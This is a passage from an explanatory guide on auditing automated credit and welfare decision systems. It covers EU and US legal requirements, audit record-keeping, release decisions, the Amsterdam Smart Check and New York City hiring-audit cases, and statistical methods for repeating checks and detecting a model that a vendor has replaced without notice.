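Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, much like the lender's written tolerances. The provider must also check its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, state how accurate the system is and keep monitoring it in use. The system must log events automatically. The lender must keep those logs and, before using the system, assess its effect on fundamental rights. The provider can usually certify a credit system without an outside auditor.

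The Act sets no maximum approval gap, so a lender could choose a threshold loose enough that its model is bound to pass. Alcarva argues that supervisors treat credit scoring as high-risk but that institutions rarely turn unfairness into a risk they can measure and control. However, separate EU laws prohibit indirect discrimination by race or sex in services, which covers neutral rules that put a group at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. An approval gap is therefore still relevant evidence under EU law, unlike under the CFPB's new rule.

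Under the Act, authorities can demand source code only if it is necessary and tests and documents have proved insufficient. This is fairly close to what Google lobbied for in 2021, although the Act also gives authorities access to the developer's documents and training data.

EU data protection law gives applicants rights over automated decisions, and two Court of Justice rulings extend those rights to credit scores. The 2023 case involved a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An auditor can help establish whether a lender relies on scores that heavily. If loan officers approved only 2 of the last 1,000 applicants with scores below a certain level, the score effectively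 determined the outcome.

The 2025 ruling concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complicated formula would not, because she might not understand it. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

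A counterfactual explanation found through queries could therefore sometimes satisfy EU law but not US law. The US rule requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a decision, and the smallest change that would reverse the decision may involve some other factor. The EU explanation must still be true of the real model, so a lender that gets a counterfactual from a surrogate should run the altered application through the real model before sending the letter.

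In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review, led by its executive Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail financial services. The review itself creates no testing duties. UK lenders remain subject to the Equality Act, which prohibits indirect discrimination, so gaps in approval rates between groups matter there too.

### Which audit results matter under each law

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on gaps in lending. In the table, "needed" means the lender must have the result or would struggle to defend itself without it.

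| Audit result | US federal law, ordinary personal loans | US home-related loans, and states that recognise disparate impact | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gap or adverse impact ratio | Irrelevant without evidence of intent | Needed | Needed |
| Results of less discriminatory alternatives | Irrelevant without evidence of intent | Needed if the gap is large | Useful for deciding whether a gap is justified |
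| Matched pairs that differ only in a sign of group membership | Useful as possible evidence of intent | Useful | Useful |
| Forecast and actual defaults | Useful; supervisors recommend the comparison to banks | Useful for showing a business need | Needed from December 2027 to support accuracy figures |
| Accurate reasons for each refusal | Needed | Needed | Needed for automated decisions, on request |
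| Logs of the system's operation | Useful for checking complaints | Useful for checking complaints | Needed from December 2027 |

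## Recording the results, deciding on release and repeating the checks

Anyone who wants to check an audit needs a record of what the auditor did, in addition to the system's logs of its own actions. If the lender's auditor reports only that the model passed, nobody can repeat the tests, dispute them or tell whether they still apply after the next update.

### What the record must contain

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) drew up a reporting checklist from 25 earlier works on AI evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The researchers scored 20 published reports on leading AI models, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 if minimal and 2 if thorough. The average score was 0.86, but auditors' access scored only 0.35, and the arrangements for choosing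 and paying them scored 0.15. The researchers judged only disclosure, so a report on a poor test could still score well. But readers need to know about access and about how auditors were chosen and paid to judge whether the auditor could have found a fault and was free to report it.

The record should also include the number of queries and the computing power used, because Goyal and colleagues found that these mattered more than access for estimating a fairness gap.

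To repeat an audit exactly, another auditor needs the same system and the same cases. The model's version number isn't enough to identify the system if the approval cut-off or the software that prepares applications has changed. For a random sample, the auditor should record the seed, the number that starts the computer's random draw, because the same list and seed produce the same sample. An auditor could still try 20 seeds and keep the sample that makes the system look best, so it's safer to fix the list first and then take the seed from something nobody controls, such as a later lottery draw.

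Auditors often adjust their methods as they go. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of public AI measurement bodies, advises evaluators to document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results, and to check automatic grading against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance mainly covers tests of what language models can do and isn't a standard for lending audits, but a lender can follow this advice. If the loan officers redefine "stable employment" after 200 files, the record should include both definitions and the number of verdicts that changed.

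A completed record for the lender might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model 3.2, its approval cut-off and the software that prepares applications, with a fingerprint of each file |
| Auditor | Outside firm on a fixed fee, chosen by the lender's risk department |
| Access | Grey-box: decisions and default probabilities |
| Cases | 7,700 applications from the shadow run of 5 October to 29 November 2026; 6,000 loans made after the training data end; 500 constructed applications |
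| Random draw | 780 shadow-run files; seed from the lottery draw of 30 November |
| Queries | 18,700, with all inputs and outputs stored |
| Policy errors (tolerance 1%) | 2 in 773 files, so the true rate is below 0.8% with 95% confidence; 7 more files disputed. Passed |
| Adverse impact ratio (tolerance 0.90) | Approval rates of 62% and 55%; ratio 0.89, with an interval from 0.85 to 0.92. Search for an alternative required |
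| Default forecast (tolerance 1 point) | Forecast 5.0%, actual 5.3%; difference 0.3 points, with a margin of 0.6. Passed |
| Repetition (no differences allowed) | Each constructed application got the same decision ten times. Passed |
| Failures found | The model reads a blank debts field as no debts. It approved 20 of 31 such applications, although policy sends incomplete forms to staff |
| Not tested | Repayment by refused applicants; applicants at other times of year; approval rates by confirmed group membership, since the auditor estimated it |
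| Valid until | Any change to the system, or 30 November 2027 |

The disputed files belong in the record because they could change the result. If all seven were errors, the error rate in the sample would be 1.2%, which is over the tolerance. The stored applications contain private details, so the lender may have to redact them before it shows the record to outsiders.

### From findings to a decision

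The lender has four options after an audit:

- Release: the model passes every test, and the lender accepts any remaining known faults in writing.
- Repair: the fault has a cause that the developers can correct, and the lender can wait.
- Restriction: the model works well for applicants whom the lender can identify in advance. For example, it could decide employees' applications while loan officers decide those of self-employed people.
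- Refusal: neither repair nor restriction would make the model good enough to use.

In this case the lender should repair the model. It passed the policy test, but the blank-field fault would cause about 130 wrong approvals a year, and the developers can probably correct it in a day. The lender could instead release the model with a restriction that sends incomplete forms to staff, but this would not address the ratio of 0.89, and the lender's plan requires it to look for a model with a smaller gap.

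The head of risk, who signed the plan, is a sensible choice to decide on release, provided that they can refuse a release and must explain in writing any departure from the plan. The developers shouldn't decide, because they want to see their model in use, and neither should a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The auditor shouldn't decide either, because they would then be partly judging their own decision in next year's audit.

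After a repair, the auditor needs fresh test cases, because the developers have seen the 20 wrong approvals and can make the model get only those right without fixing the underlying fault. Reusing the random sample is also risky. A model with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 773-file test, but if the developers try ten repairs and keep any that passes, the chance can reach 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰, if the results are independent). The lender receives about 960 applications a week, so it can draw a new sample after one more week. Applications with blank fields are rarer, so the auditor should construct new ones, including some with fields other than debts left blank, in case the repair covers only debts. The old failures are still worth rerunning after every update, to check that the fault hasn't come back.

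### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model shows why fresh cases matter. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation, a job caseworkers did at the time. Investigators could demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. More than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find real problems in a larger share of them.

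The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 details about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged any application that scored above 0.56. In Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, journalists who analysed the model with the city's help point out a weakness in the training data. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people.

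The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. These are the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

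The first three measures show the model treating non-Dutch applicants worse, and the last shows the opposite. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

In May 2022 the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch people about 30% more often than Dutch people, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, who more often wrongly flagged Dutch people and women.

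The developers then reweighted the training data, as Alcarva did for loans, to weaken the link between a non-Western nationality and the label "investigation worthy". The nationality gap almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city claimed in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

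A council of benefit recipients and advocates had told the city in March 2022 to stop, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model. This time the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch people more often than non-Dutch people. It also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off score was too low, which would have been easy to correct, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

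Chance may account for some of the reversal. Suppose that half of the 1,600 applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The margin of error on that 3.3-point difference would be 3.6 points, so the pilot could have missed a moderate bias or exaggerated a small one. The city may also have had no human selections to compare with the model's. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing the same applications.

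The pilot's manager, Paul de Koning, conceded that the city couldn't be certain the model wasn't discriminating, but he and others wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. The city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. On this evidence Groot Wassink was right to stop, because the model had no proven benefit to weigh against the risk of bias. But the city went back to using caseworkers who had shown bias in its own test. An organisation that rejects a model should apply the same tolerance to the process it keeps.

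Amsterdam was unusually open and gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model. But when the city reran its analysis for them, it couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data. Storing the random seed and the list of cases would probably have prevented this.

### New York City's yearly audits

Local Law 144 makes part of the audit record public. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants in New York City have had to publish a summary of an independent bias audit, with selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex and race. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its published ratios are very low.

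*Null Compliance* (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from only 13. The others didn't necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that replace or heavily influence human decisions. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, and outsiders can't easily check those decisions.

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for about 18 months and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An applicant could have learned nothing about the tool from some of the audits, because the auditors had made up the scores with a random number generator.

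In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose a tool selects 40 of the 100 applicants known to belong to a group, and the group of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 belong to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 27% (40 ÷ 150, if none of them were selected) to 60% (90 ÷ 150, if all were). Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that, in the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.80. The figure was 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

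Repeating the audits every year didn't work well either. The researchers could find 2024 successors for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the previous one. Some new reports seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones, so they couldn't show whether anything had changed since. Without version numbers, readers also couldn't tell whether a different ratio reflected new applicants or a new tool. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require version numbers and a public archive run by the enforcement agency.

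The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. The State Comptroller judged this system "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

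Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that an operator told one test caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement. By their account, the department saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to monitor whether audits are up to date. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. This is a serious gap because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists.

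### When to repeat the checks

Even a well-enforced yearly audit can become outdated within days. If a vendor replaces its hiring tool a week after the audit, the published ratios will describe the old tool for nearly a year. Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors state in advance which changes would make their results obsolete. For the lender, the list might be:

| Change | Checks to repeat |
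|---|---|
| The lender retrains the model, or the vendor supplies a new version | All of them |
| The lender moves the approval cut-off | Approval gaps and adverse impact ratios |
| The application form or the software behind it changes | Constructed applications with known answers |
| A language model gets new instructions | Matched pairs, repetition and a random check |
| The mix of applicants changes | Random check, approval gaps and default forecast |

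The lender still needs fixed intervals, because these triggers work only if somebody notices the change. A gradual shift in applicants is especially easy to miss. Lenders often look for one with the population stability index, which adds up the following over all categories of applicant:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If self-employed people rise from 10% of applicants to 20%, the index is 0.1 × ln 2 − 0.1 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.9) = 0.08. Values below 0.1 count as stable under a common rule of thumb. But the model's overall error rate rises from 2.8% to 3.6%, given the error rates from the earlier stratified sample. The lender should therefore set a separate trigger for any group on which the model does badly.

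A reasonable schedule would be to run the constructed applications every week, calculate approval gaps every quarter and repeat the whole audit every year. An auditor who tests this often should use the sequential methods described earlier, or false alarms will accumulate.

### How much an old sample shows about a new version

Suppose a random check has shown that a model's error rate is below 0.8%, and the lender then retrains it. The old result doesn't automatically apply to the new version, but the lender can find out how much of it still holds by running both versions on the same applications:

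new error rate ≤ old error rate + share of applications that only the new version gets wrong

If the versions disagree on 154 of the 7,700 shadow-run applications, or 2%, the new version's error rate could be as high as 2.8%. The loan officers can lower this limit by reviewing the 154. If they find only 8 where the new version is wrong and the old one was right, the disagreements add 0.1 points instead of 2, and the limit falls to 0.9%. The lender has then shown that the new version is within the 1% tolerance on these applications by checking 154 files instead of 773.

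This saving disappears as the versions disagree more often. If they disagree on 15% of applications, the officers would have to review 1,155 files, and a fresh sample would be less work. The comparison also doesn't show how the new version handles new kinds of applicant. If the developers used the shadow-run applications for retraining, the new version may do better on them than it will on others. If the vendor has already withdrawn the old version, the lender can still compare the new decisions with the stored ones.

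### Detecting a model replaced without notice

A vendor that runs the model on its own servers can replace it without telling the lender. To detect this, the lender can regularly submit the same set of applications and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. If a conventional scoring model gives a different answer to an identical application, something in the system has changed.

If the new version decides 1% of applications differently, the lender needs to test 299 randomly chosen applications for a 95% chance of noticing the change, the same number needed to catch a vendor that alters 1% of its audit answers. The lender can test fewer if it chooses applications close to the cut-off, because their decisions are more likely to change. Comparing scores works better still, because retraining usually changes them slightly even when every decision stays the same.

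A language model can give different answers to the same application, so the lender has to compare approval rates over many runs rather than single answers. Suppose the model approved a borderline application in 120 of 200 runs in January and in 90 of 200 runs in March. The approval rate has fallen by 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, so the model or its settings have probably changed. If the lender tracks 20 such applications, it should correct for the number of comparisons.

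Matching answers suggest that the model has not changed, but they do not prove it. A new version may differ only on applications outside the fixed set, or the vendor may recognise the set and send it to the old model. The lender can make the set harder to recognise by mixing it into ordinary traffic and replacing some of the applications each month. The contract should also require the vendor to give the version number with every decision and to announce changes in advance. Advance notice would give the lender time to test a new version before it decides any real applications, and the lender could use the fixed set to check that the vendor is complying with the contract.
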